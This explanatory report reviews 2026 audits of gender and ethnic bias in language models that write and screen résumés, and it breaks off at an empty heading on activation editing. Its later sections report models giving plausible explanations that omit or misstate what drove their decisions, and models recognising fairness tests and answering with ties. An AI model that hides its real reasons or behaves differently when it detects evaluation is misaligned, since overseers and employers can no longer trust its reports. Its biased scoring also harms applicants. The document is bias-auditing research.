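Suppose 100 people apply for engineering jobs, ten of them women, and 100 apply for nursing jobs, ten of them men. The model gives a score of 77 to every applicant of the majority gender and 75 to every applicant of the minority gender. The women's average is (10 × 75 + 90 × 77) ÷ 100 = 76.8, and the men's is the same. An audit that pools the two occupations finds no gap, although the model has marked down every woman in engineering and every man in nursing.

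Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, thinks this explains why earlier studies disagreed. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of experts' comments on the study, he recommends auditing hiring systems one occupation at a time. The explanation fits the moderate advantage for women that Gaebler and colleagues found, because all their applications were for teaching posts and most American teachers are women. It also fits the pattern Armstrong and colleagues found for women in male-dominated jobs. It doesn't explain disagreements over race, which the Bocconi experiments did not vary.

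Even a 2.7% difference in scores matters to candidates close to a cut-off. In a simulation of the first stage of hiring, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass in occupations with fewer than 10% women. With that gap and equal numbers of men and women, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's would be 0.91 if half of all candidates passed. If only one in ten passed, the ratio would be 0.61, well under the four-fifths threshold.

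The models also suggested salaries. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, they recommended on average 1.6% less for women than for men with comparable details, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The gap reached about $186 in occupations where men's and women's actual pay differs most. The average gap in screening scores, by contrast, was close to zero. Carrasco Farré points out that the average gap in suggested salaries is far smaller than the real pay gap. But the suggestions could affect pay even if no employer uses a model, because a woman who takes the figure as an objective valuation may ask for less in an interview.

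When the researchers signalled gender only with a name, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in occupations with a large pay gap, while GPT 5.4 suggested higher pay for them.

Attempts to correct the models with instructions mostly failed. Asking for gender neutrality made almost no difference. Asking the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20% in every occupation, many times the gap it was supposed to close. In the DAIQ experiments, a similar neutrality prompt almost stopped models from guessing users' gender. The difference is that a model can openly decline to guess in one word, while a small shift in a score gives it nothing obvious to avoid.

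An earlier summary of the project by Elass, Gauthier, Nozza and Profeta reported that the models discriminated against women and that this bias grew when models both wrote and screened the applications. In the published results, women score lower only in some occupations. AI companies released several generations of models between the registration and the publication, so the change may be due to the models, the analysis or both.

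All the experiments were in English and used the US labour market as their reference. They did not follow real applicants, so they can't show how many women have lost interviews this way.

### German words that survive neutralisation

Unlike most English job titles, German ones usually have a masculine and a feminine form, so a German résumé can reveal the applicant's gender in almost every line. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) neutralised these forms and tested whether gender could still be recovered.

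The researchers gave the models a profile as well as a name. A German job-matching company supplied anonymised questionnaires in which real people had ticked their skills, personal qualities and job preferences. The researchers drew 30 of these profiles at random and paired each with 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women. This gave 1,200 combinations for each model. Each man shared a surname with one of the women. Every applicant was 40, and the first names were common among people born in 1985. The profiles left out employers, institutions and dates, and the prompt told the model to make realistic assumptions about missing details.

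The researchers then deleted the personal details and any mention of the name elsewhere. They changed feminine job titles to the basic form, so that *Beraterin* (a female consultant) became *Berater*. They replaced pairs such as *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman) with a combined form, *Kauf-mann/-frau*. Finally, they removed very common words, reduced the rest to their dictionary forms and dropped any word that appeared in fewer than ten résumés.

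A simple classifier then tried to tell which résumés a model had written for men. It represented each résumé as a list of word weights:

weight = (frequency of the word in the résumé) × (log(1,200 ÷ number of résumés containing the word) + 1)

A word that appears in every résumé has a multiplier of 1, while a word found in only 120 has a multiplier of about 3.3. The classifier multiplied each weight by a learned coefficient, added the results and converted the total into a probability that the name was a man's. Its training method pushes most coefficients to zero, which leaves a short list of useful words. The researchers repeated the test with 30 splits of the data and always kept résumés from the same profile together, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising a profile.

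| Model | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for ethnicity | Word linked to women | Words linked to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% | *Fachkraft* | *Fach-mann/-frau* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% | *Fachkraft* | *Profi* |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% | *Fachkraft* | *Sport*, *ergebnisorientiert* (goal-oriented) |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The word *Fachkraft*, which means a specialist of any gender, was selected in all 30 runs for all three models. In Gemini's résumés, a one-standard-deviation increase in the word's weight multiplied the odds that the name was a woman's by about 4.7.

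German words for a specialist include the masculine *Fachmann*, the feminine *Fachfrau* and the gender-neutral *Fachkraft*. The neutralisation replaced both gendered words with *Fach-mann/-frau*, but in GPT-4o-mini's résumés this combined form still indicated that the candidate was a man. This is probably because the model wrote *Fachmann* for men but preferred *Fachkraft* to *Fachfrau* for women, so the combined form would appear more often in men's résumés.

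Leininger and colleagues conclude that overtly gendered wording does not drive the result. That is true of the cleaned text, but part of the signal probably started as a gendered noun. Merging all three words and retraining the classifier would test this. On average, the classifiers kept only about five words for GPT-4o-mini and seven for Gemini, so a longer replacement list might remove much of the signal. Some might remain, since a classifier built to keep few words will ignore others that carry the same information.

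The researchers also compared the résumés against standard lists of words about ambition and achievement, which people associate with men, and about warmth and cooperation, which people associate with women. They found no consistent gender difference across the models. In the Bocconi experiments, by contrast, the models portrayed women as helpful and friendly. The results may differ because the German questionnaires already specified personal qualities, which left the models less to invent. When the Bocconi researchers supplied more detail about education and experience, the writing also became less stereotyped, although the bias in screening remained.

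The classifier could barely recover ethnicity, with a highest accuracy of 56.6%, on résumés from the largest version of Qwen. But a few résumés can contain very strong cues even when accuracy is near 50%. The word that the classifier most often selected for GPT-4o-mini was *Muttersprache* (mother tongue), usually in phrases such as "Türkisch (Muttersprache)". A recruiter who reads that phrase will have little doubt about the applicant's background. The classifier looked only at single words, and *Muttersprache* could equally follow *Deutsch*, so the word alone did little to identify ethnicity.

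### When one model reads what another wrote

When a model writes *Fachkraft* on a woman's résumé, or calls her supportive where it would have called a man decisive, it adds a cue that she may not notice and, unlike a hobby on an anonymised résumé, did not choose to include. If the employer uses a model to screen applications, that model may respond to the cue even after software has removed her name.

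The screening model might infer from the wording that the applicant is a woman and score her accordingly, or it might score the description of a decisive engineer higher than that of a helpful one without inferring any gender. Better anonymisation could prevent the first problem but not the second, because the woman would still have the weaker résumé. The classifier's 81% accuracy shows that the first is possible, but not which of the two explains the effect of wording on scores. The German experiment did not test whether wording affects scores, since Leininger and colleagues had no model score the résumés.

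Applicants may also have good reason to use these tools. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* (July 2026) reports that, in tests, two AI recruitment platforms scored generic AI-written CVs higher than human-written ones, even though the AI-written CVs lacked obvious information. If this is common, an applicant who avoids AI to keep stereotypes out of a résumé may lose more than she gains. Leininger and colleagues suggest leaving the name and other demographic details out of the prompt, which takes no extra effort, but the model will then rely on its default assumptions.

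Most people who use a model to write a résumé already have one, or at least a career to describe. Inventing a career leaves the most opportunity for stereotyping, so the experiments in this section probably overstate how much a model stereotypes when it edits a real résumé. The Bocconi researchers' finding of weaker stereotyping with detailed prompts supports this.

Models also invent details when they edit real résumés. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) had three open-weight models tailor real résumés to real job postings, all from before ChatGPT. Depending on the set-up, between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences contained something the original résumé did not support. The study screened candidates with an automated score for how closely each résumé matched the posting. After a single rewrite, more than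 half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20 had lost their places.

Removing or replacing the unsupported content undid nearly all of the apparent improvement in match. But more than a third of the original top five still lost their places, so rewording alone can change who gets seen. This matters for the German result, where the difference between men and women was a choice between synonyms that a fact-check would not have flagged.

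Pappalardo studied rankings, not gender, so these figures don't show whether a model makes up different things for women and men. To find out, researchers could give a model the same real résumé twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, ask it to improve both, and have a second model score the results with the names removed.

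## Anonymised résumés in Singapore and Sydney

Screening software can delete applicants' names before a model reads their résumés. Two experiments from 2026 tested what models could infer from the remaining text. In March, Tan and colleagues reported on 18 models that judged résumés for jobs in Singapore. The models could tell an applicant's ethnicity and gender from a few closing lines about languages and hobbies, and they tended to favour Chinese and Caucasian men. In September, Chen and Xiao tested résumés for jobs in Sydney in *Beyond the Name* (2026). Their models could also infer applicants' backgrounds, but Chen and Xiao attribute the apparent gaps in outcomes to the way auditors ask for decisions.

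### One nurse, 41 résumés

Tan and colleagues collected 100 real job advertisements in Singapore, five for each of 20 occupations, and excluded any that required a particular language or ethnicity. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one résumé for each job, giving every candidate some weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience or a missing secondary skill. Without these weaknesses, a candidate might score 100 whatever the hobbies were, which would hide any advantage from a hobby.

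One advertisement is for a staff nurse with at least two years' experience in an operating theatre. The invented applicant has a nursing degree from the National University of Singapore and has worked on a medical-surgical ward since June 2022, but lists no job in an operating theatre. The résumé ends with a section called "Additional Information", which has blanks for languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies.

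The researchers filled these blanks with details meant to suggest one of eight groups, made up of four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian) and two genders. Each group had five sets of details, which gives 40 versions of the nurse's résumé. Three of them end like this:

| Group | Languages | Activity | Volunteering | Hobbies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese man | English, Mandarin | Robotics Club (Hardware Lead) | Repairing electronics | Building custom PCs, mechanical keyboards |
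| Malay woman | English, Malay | Red Crescent Youth | Serving meals at youth programmes | Caring for younger siblings, cooking family recipes |
| Indian woman | English, Tamil | St. John Ambulance Brigade (Sergeant) | Befriending nursing home residents | Following family-oriented TV serials |

All 41 versions of the résumé list the same degree, work history and skills. The neutral version has no closing section. Repeating this for 100 jobs gives 4,100 résumés. The details in the closing sections are deliberately stereotypical, which makes the experiment a stress test. Real applicants' closing lines may be much less revealing.

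### Recovering ethnicity and gender field by field

When Tan and colleagues asked models to name the applicant's ethnicity and gender, the F1 scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. They instructed the models to make a best guess from stereotypes and to answer "Unsure" only if a résumé had no markers. The prompt included an example in which a rugby player who speaks Italian and Spanish was labelled a Caucasian man. As in the DAIQ experiments, these scores measure only what a model can guess when asked.

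The researchers then deleted fields one at a time, in the order hobbies, volunteering, activities and languages, to see which ones the models relied on. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash, with the gender scores of the older Gemini 2.5 Flash for comparison.

| Fields left in the résumé | Ethnicity, Gemini 3 Flash | Gender, Gemini 3 Flash | Gender, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 | 0.237 |
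| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 | 0.246 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 | 0.579 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 | 0.676 |
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 | 0.911 |

The line listing languages was enough on its own to identify ethnicity. Each added field made gender easier to identify, similar to how weak cues add up in the worked example with baking.

The ethnicity score of 0.130 with no fields left is consistent with a model that mostly guesses Chinese, Singapore's majority group, when it has no other information. A model that labelled every applicant Chinese would get an F1 of 0.40 for the Chinese group and zero for the other three, which averages 0.10.

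The researchers deleted fields in a fixed order and kept languages until the end, so they never tested the other fields without languages. The ablation therefore shows that languages are sufficient to infer ethnicity, but not that deleting them would prevent the inference. Volunteering at a mosque or dancing Bharatanatyam would probably reveal ethnicity just as well. The order also affects the results for gender. Activities produced the largest gain, but hobbies might have produced a similar one if the researchers had added them first.

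People also infer ethnicity and gender from these cues. Tan and colleagues recruited 32 working professionals, 29 of them Chinese, through a contact at a public-sector organisation in Singapore. Each person judged five résumés and saw the closing section one field at a time, with languages last. They rated 88.8% of the résumés as realistic. With no closing section, they answered "cannot determine" for ethnicity 87.5% of the time and for gender 78.1% of the time. With all four fields visible, these rates fell to 3.8% for ethnicity and 22.5% for gender.

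The final human F1 scores were 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender. These scores must exclude the "cannot determine" answers, because people abstained on 22.5% of résumés, which would limit F1 to about 0.87 if abstentions counted as misses. When people did answer, they were therefore almost always right about gender. They made no hiring decisions, so the study has a human baseline for how well identity can be inferred from the résumés, but not for bias.

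### Two ways of picking a candidate

Tan and colleagues tested decisions in two settings. The first was direct comparison, in which a model read a job advertisement and two résumés, one with a closing section and one without, and answered A, B or Tie. The researchers ran every comparison twice, with the résumés in opposite orders. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so a model with no preference would give every group a win rate of 0.5.

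In the second setting, the model scored each résumé on its own, from 1 to 100. For each job, the researchers recorded which of the 41 versions received the highest score. If the closing section made no difference, all 41 would tie and every group would have a top-score rate of 100%.

Chinese men did best in both settings, with an average rank across the models of 1.47 in direct comparisons and 2.25 in scoring, where 1 is best and 8 is worst. Indian applicants came last in direct comparisons, with average ranks between 6.31 and 6.50, and Malay women came last in scoring, at 6.64. Men ranked above women of the same ethnicity in both settings, except that Malay women ranked above Malay men in direct comparisons.

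Ranks don't show the size of the differences, which were fairly small. These are the average win rates in direct comparisons when the models gave no explanation:

| Type of occupation | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | 0.592 | 0.581 | 0.562 | 0.556 |
| Mostly women | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| Roughly balanced | 0.648 | 0.608 | 0.593 | 0.580 |

For each model, the researchers also subtracted the lowest of the eight groups' rates from the highest. This gap averaged between 6.3 and 7.2 percentage points, depending on the setting and on whether the model had to give an explanation.

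A gap of that size matters more when few résumés get the top score. In a follow-up with a slightly different scoring prompt, GPT-5-mini gave the top score to 8.1% of résumés on average, with a gap of 4.2 points between the best and worst groups. If the average lies midway between those two groups' rates, the selection-rate ratio is about 0.59. Mistral Small had a larger gap, 7.4 points, but gave the top score to 74.5% of résumés, so its ratio is about 0.91 on the same assumption.

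Some of the disparity is probably due to chance. The lowest and highest of eight groups will almost always differ a little, even if a model treats them alike. In the scoring setting, about 30% of résumés reached the top score. If each of 500 résumés per group independently had that same 30% chance, the best and worst groups would still differ by nearly six points on average. Résumés for the same job share most of their text, so the results aren't independent, and the chance gap should be smaller than that. Even so, an average disparity of 0.063 is weak evidence of bias by itself.

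The models' agreement about the order of the groups is better evidence. Tan and colleagues measured it with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, and got values between 0.42 and 0.73. Eighteen models ranking the groups at random would almost never agree this much. However, Tan and colleagues gave all 18 models the same five sets of details for each group. If one set of Malay details happened to be unimpressive, every model might score it lower, which would look like agreement about Malay applicants. Adding sets of details would do more to rule this out than adding models.

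The advantage for men is surprising because several other audits found the opposite. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) summarises a test by Rozado of 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly every model favoured women. Gaebler and colleagues also found a moderate advantage for women when they varied names. One possible reason is that a name indicates gender but little about what the person can do, while "building custom PCs" indicates both.

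The rankings also varied with the type of job. Chinese men ranked first for 15 of the 18 models in gender-balanced occupations, 12 in male-dominated ones and only 4 in female-dominated ones. This resembles the Bocconi experiments, in which models scored women lower in male-dominated jobs and higher in female-dominated ones.

### Asking the model to explain itself

Tan and colleagues ran both settings again with a prompt that asked the model to explain its reasons in two or three sentences before giving its verdict or score. An employer might hope that this would make the model judge more carefully.

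In scoring, the disparity between groups rose slightly on average, from 0.063 to 0.072, though it shrank for eight models and grew for ten. In direct comparisons, it shrank for nine models and grew for nine.

The researchers also measured how far each model's average was from the ideal of a 0.5 win rate or a 100% top-score rate. With explanations, this distance grew for 12 of 18 models in direct comparisons, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24), and for nine of 18 in scoring. These tests support the conclusion that explanations don't reliably help, but not the abstract's stronger claim that they tend to amplify bias. The paper also gives three different figures for the average distance in direct comparisons with explanations: 0.279 in the main results, 0.288 in the discussion and 0.222 in the appendix. The average without explanations is about 0.20 in all three places.

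An explanation can also be wrong about why the model chose a candidate. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on pairs of equally qualified candidates. Some models described the two as equal but then gave a false reason for choosing one, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. A recruiter cannot tell from such an explanation whether a cue to ethnicity or gender affected the decision.

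### The same language line for everyone

If résumés reveal ethnicity mainly through the languages listed, an employer could delete that field. Chen and Xiao tested whether this would work by listing only English, with professional proficiency, for every applicant.

The researchers wrote 20 résumés for four professional occupations in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, which differed only in the closing section. In one version, this section had no group markers. In the other 30, it described community involvement, activities and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. The cues came in three strengths, which the researchers call explicit, community and subtle, with two separately written texts for each combination of background and strength. They gave the resulting 620 résumés to nine open-weight models with between 8 and 36 billion parameters,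 the adjustable numbers inside a model.

The models named the intended group for 75.7% of the marked résumés, even though they could answer "Cannot determine". With explicit cues, every model was right every time. With subtle cues, the best model was right 69.0% of the time and the worst 8.6%. An audit that used only explicit cues would have made the models look equally good at inferring ethnicity.

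The 0.757 is the share of marked résumés for which the model gave the intended answer. It is not directly comparable with the F1 scores from Singapore, which also fall when a model names a group too often. The subtle cues, which had no equivalent in the Singapore résumés, also lower the Sydney average. But the Sydney result shows that models can infer ethnicity from the rest of the closing section when the languages are the same, a question the Singapore ablation left open.

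### Forced choices and the order of candidates

Chen and Xiao then asked the models to compare each résumé with a version that had no closing section, again in both orders. One prompt forbade ties, another allowed them and a third encouraged them. When the models could call a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time. When they had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first.

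When the models had to choose between an Anglo and a non-Anglo applicant, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, less than half the four-fifths threshold. The gap disappeared when the models could declare a tie, so Chen and Xiao call the ratio spurious.

A forced choice exaggerates small preferences. If a model very slightly favours the Anglo candidate in every pair, it will choose that candidate every time, and the ratio will be zero. The ratio measures how consistently the model favours one group, but not how strongly.

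But the preference for the first résumé can't explain the 0.39. If each pair appears in both orders, a model that always picks the first résumé gives each candidate one win, for a ratio of 1. A ratio of 0.39 means that the Anglo applicant won about 72% of the time. Assuming that Chen and Xiao balanced the comparisons with Anglo applicants in this way, something in the text must have caused the difference. It may have been ethnicity, or the quality of the particular texts, since there were only two for each group at each strength.

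Allowing ties hides any slight preference the model has, so a tie doesn't show that the model has none. Ties would also be little help to an employer with 50 applicants and five interview slots, because a person or a program would still have to break them. If the software forces the model to rank everyone, a slight preference could decide who gets an interview.

Other audits confirm that response options matter, but not always as Chen and Xiao found. In tests by Castleman and colleagues, most models picked a winner in more than 10% of equally qualified pairs even though they could abstain. When the models had to choose, they picked White men least often. Women and Black candidates kept their advantage when the models could abstain, so allowing ties does not always remove a gap.

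Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models ranked four applications equal every time when they differed only in names suggesting different races, and also when they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models usually described a test of fairness or bias, even if only a hobby or neighbourhood had varied. A tie may therefore mean only that the model detected several copies of the same document.

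Vohra and Ravikiran eliminated the ties by mixing the names among applications of varying quality, and they still found no racial gap that they could distinguish from zero. In hiring, they could rule out an average penalty of more than about 0.05 of a place in a ranking of four. This is stronger evidence of equal treatment than a tie between near-copies, but it applies only to names. A similar test with hobbies and languages would be more relevant to anonymised résumés.

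The preferred position varies between models. Candidates listed first gained about 0.11 of a place in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, which was at least as large as any demographic effect they measured. In *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), four other models favoured the résumé that came second, and two of them chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate came first. Auditors therefore need to run every comparison in both orders, because they can't assume that the first candidate has an advantage.

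### Why Singapore showed a gap and Sydney did not

Tan and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and allowed ties. They also used a scoring setting without pairs, which produced a similar ordering of the groups. The problems with forced choices therefore can't explain the Singapore results, and the two studies must differ for another reason.

The scoring results conflict less than they seem to. Chen and Xiao found that minority applicants' average scores differed from Anglo applicants' by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Tan and colleagues reported how often each group reached the top score, which can differ widely between groups with nearly equal averages. Suppose every applicant in one group scores 85, while in another group nine in ten score 85 and one in ten scores 84. The averages differ by only 0.1 points, but the top-score rates differ by ten percentage points.

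Chen and Xiao also calculated top-score rates, but with only 20 base résumés, the uncertainty was too large to tell whether there was a gap. The order of the groups also varied from model to model. Their results rule out a large common effect on scores, but not a gap in top-score rates like the one in Singapore.

The Sydney applicants were also stronger. They met every mandatory requirement and 80% to 90% of the desirable ones, and most models shortlisted all of them. The Singapore applicants fell slightly short of the requirements, so a minor detail was more likely to change the decision.

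A yes-or-no shortlisting decision can stay the same even when résumés differ by much more than a hobby. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. The absence of a shortlisting gap in Sydney is therefore weak evidence that the models did not detect applicants' backgrounds.

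The languages listed on the résumés may explain part of the difference between the cities, because they varied in Singapore but not in Sydney. If models favour Mandarin speakers but give little weight to community activities, both sets of results would follow. Researchers could test this by listing the same languages on every Singapore résumé and leaving the other details unchanged.

The studies differ in other ways that make a direct comparison difficult. Chen and Xiao used only open-weight models of moderate size, while Tan and colleagues also tested commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The groups and the local majority also differ. Because Chen and Xiao varied ethnicity but not gender, their results have no bearing on the advantage for men in Singapore.

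### Whether a hobby is irrelevant to the job

Tan and colleagues count any effect of the closing section as a fault because they assume that its contents are irrelevant to the job. Castleman and colleagues assume something similar when they require a valid decision to ignore unrelated hobbies. The nurse's résumé shows why it is hard to ensure that such details are irrelevant. Red Crescent Youth and the St. John Ambulance Brigade teach first aid, so an employer could reasonably prefer a nurse who belonged to either. An employer hiring for a software job could likewise prefer a member of the robotics club.

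The sets also differ in how often they include a position of responsibility, such as team captain, club president or patrol leader. Seven of the ten Chinese sets include one, compared with three of the ten Caucasian sets (not counting a lead role in a school musical), one Indian set and no Malay sets. This nearly matches the order of the win rates, with Chinese applicants first, Caucasian applicants second and the other two groups close together. A model that rewarded leadership would produce a similar ranking without inferring anyone's ethnicity. Rewarding leadership would not explain the advantage for men, because women held slightly more of these positions.

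Tan and colleagues offer two replies to the objection about job relevance. The first is that the order of the ethnic groups is much the same in male-dominated, female-dominated and balanced occupations, so a good match between certain hobbies and jobs can't be the whole explanation. But these categories group occupations by the gender of their workers, not by the skills they need. The balanced category, which has the largest gap, includes data scientists, who might benefit from robotics, and waiters and customer service managers, who might benefit from Mandarin. Leadership could be an advantage in all three categories.

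The second reply is more convincing. For 98 of the jobs, the researchers made new résumés whose closing section contained only the language line, and used four of the smaller models to compare them with the neutral versions. The version with Chinese-associated languages had the highest win rate with all four models. The gap between the best and worst language groups ranged from 0.008 for Mistral Small to 0.133 for GPT-5-mini. Leadership roles, robotics and first aid can't explain these gaps, because none of them appeared in these résumés.

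The researchers excluded jobs that required a language skill, but Mandarin could still help a nurse or a waiter in a city where about three-quarters of residents are Chinese. The test therefore can't separate a preference for Chinese applicants from a preference for people who can speak to more patients or customers.

One way to separate them would be to add Mandarin to the résumés of applicants whose other details suggest that they are Malay or Indian. If this raised their win rates as much as it did for Chinese applicants, the models would probably be rewarding the skill. Employers still might not be allowed to select for Mandarin, since the law can restrict even a useful criterion when it disadvantages a group.

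We also can't use the language test to study gender, because the ablation showed that language lines contain almost no information about it. The advantage for men therefore depends entirely on activities, volunteering and hobbies, which may have some value for the job.

### The missing section as a baseline

The neutral résumés in Singapore have no cues to ethnicity or gender, but they also lack the closing section that the other résumés have. All four ethnic groups had win rates above 0.5 against the neutral résumés in every type of occupation, which suggests that the models generally preferred a résumé with a closing section, whatever it contained. In the language-only test, GPT-5-mini gave résumés that listed Chinese-associated languages a win rate of 0.89 against those with no closing section.

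Chen and Xiao could separate the effect of ethnic cues from the effect of adding a closing section because they also wrote a closing section without ethnic cues. In forced choices against the version with no closing section, the models chose the version without cues 64.8% of the time and the versions with cues between 58.8% and 63.4% of the time. Chen and Xiao interpret this as a preference for completeness. That explains why every version with a closing section won more than half the time, but not why the one without cues did best, because the others were just as complete. The ethnic cues may have counted slightly against a résumé, or the text without them may have been better written.

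Because the neutral résumé lacked a closing section, one of the two Singapore measures, the distance from a win rate of 0.5, mixes bias with a preference for completeness. This makes it a poor measure of discrimination. The gaps between groups are more reliable, since every group had a closing section and the comparison with the neutral résumé was the same for all of them. Directly comparing, say, a Malay and a Chinese applicant would avoid the problem.

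This preference could also affect applicants who leave out their hobbies to avoid being stereotyped. If other candidates fill in the section, the omission may hurt them more than the stereotype would. An employer who deletes the section from every résumé avoids this problem but loses any useful information it contained.

Deleting particular words or fields is less effective. Software can easily find a line that lists languages, but a sentence about helping at a community festival is not labelled as a cue to ethnicity. Leininger and colleagues found that even a choice between two German words for a specialist could indicate gender. Removing the closing section would also leave the rest of the résumé in place. That part was identical for every group in both experiments, but real applicants also differ in where they studied and worked.

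## College affiliations and the model's internal representation of race

An employer who deletes hobbies and languages from a résumé usually keeps the applicant's education, and some American colleges are strongly associated with one racial group. Howard University and Morehouse College, for example, are historically Black colleges, founded to educate Black Americans when most other colleges excluded them. Karvonen and Marks tested whether naming such a college on an anonymised résumé would change a model's decision to interview the applicant. They then edited the model's internal activity to see whether race was the reason.

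### Gaps that appear with a longer prompt

In their first test, the researchers took 111 real résumés of information technology workers, added names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. One reminded the model that discrimination is illegal, and another told it not to favour or penalise historically disadvantaged groups.

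The racial gap averaged 2 percentage points or less for each of four open-weight models when the prompt was short. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The gap rose to 11.6 points for Mistral Small 24B and 10.3 for Gemma-3 12B with Meta's description and the same instructions against bias. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

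The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted the praise of diversity from the Meta careers page text, so that praise probably doesn't explain their direction. The gaps also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

In another test, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to give a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, and the prompt told them to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks report that reasoning removed the racial gap and that the demand for selectivity brought it back. Their detailed figures for GPT-4o don't quite fit this account, because its gap averaged 3.9 points with reasoning alone and 4.6 with selectivity added. Its interview rates changed much more, falling from about 78% for White names and 82% for Black names to 18% and 22%, which lowered the selection-rate ratio from 0.95 to 0.79.

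Meta's description may also have had its effect partly by making the models stricter. With the short prompt, the four open-weight models accepted between 86% and 95% of résumés, so a name could change few decisions. With the longer prompt, the two models with large gaps, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B, accepted only 40% and 54%. The other two still accepted about 80% and had gaps of 2.1 and 3.9 points. As with the strong applicants in Sydney, an audit in which nearly everyone passes can miss a preference that would affect a selective employer's decisions.

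The longer prompts were still not fully realistic, since they named a type of job but didn't describe its duties or requirements in detail. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and Gao and colleagues found no significant gap by race or gender in GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026. However, their prompt named the employer without describing its culture or asking for selectivity, so they didn't test the conditions that produced the gaps here.

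### One line naming a college

For the college test, Karvonen and Marks removed the applicants' personal details and added one line to each résumé, listing the applicant as an active member of the "Alumni Tech Network" of Howard, Morehouse, Georgetown or Emory. Georgetown, in Washington, and Emory, in Atlanta, are predominantly White institutions. The prompt again included Meta's description and an instruction against bias.

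All four open-weight models selected applicants from Howard and Morehouse for interviews more often. The gap averaged 7.6 percentage points for both Mistral and Gemma-3 12B, 2.6 for Gemma-3 27B and 2.4 for Gemma-2 27B. The two smaller gaps amount to five or six extra interviews per 222 applications. Mistral's gap ranged from 4.5 to 13.1 points depending on the wording of the instruction.

The two models with the largest gaps for names also had the largest gaps for colleges. This would be expected if both cues worked through race, but these models also had the most borderline decisions, which any cue could change. The comparison included no résumés without a college line, so it can't show whether Howard and Morehouse helped applicants or Georgetown and Emory hurt them.

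The colleges also differ in what they imply about gender. Morehouse is a men's college, while the other three admit both men and women. Since the models tended to favour women, this difference probably made the gap smaller.

### Reasons that leave out race

An employer may not be able to catch this kind of bias by reading the model's reasoning. Karvonen and Marks searched for keywords in the explanations from tests with significant gaps, and also had GPT-4o review them. They found no explanation that mentioned race or gender.

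They also examined the longer reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the name, but it never mentioned this in its reasoning. One of these résumés described an applicant with about 20 years of mostly military IT experience and a degree in electrical engineering. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, the model noted the lack of private-sector experience and the unpolished format, but considered the skills transferable and recommended an interview. When the applicant was named Todd Baker, it listed similar strengths and concerns and rejected him.

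Either explanation looks reasonable by itself. A single changed decision could also be due to chance, so an explanation that omits race may be accurate for one candidate. The stronger evidence is that the decisions favoured one group on average and none of the explanations accounted for this.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used the same résumé dataset to test seven models with an automated search for bias. A language model proposed attributes that might affect a decision, and the search compared versions of each résumé with and without them. The researchers counted a bias as unmentioned if the tested model cited the attribute in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed. They found unmentioned biases of about 3 to 5 points, again in favour of women and Black-sounding names.

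The models' responses did mention some other influences. Moving an applicant's address from a distant country to the job's city raised the interview rate by 20 points, and the responses always cited location when it changed the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast also often discussed race, mentioning one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

Training a model to reason did not clearly make it disclose more of what influenced its decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a standard model built on the same base. In loan decisions, each model mentioned about 97% of the attributes that significantly affected its answers and omitted three.

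Two other studies found a similar mismatch between reasoning and answers. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* tested five models and found that the correlation between bias in their reasoning and bias in their answers was usually below 0.6. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes models that produce arguments for "yes" both when asked if X is bigger than Y and when asked if Y is bigger than X.

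### Editing the model's activations

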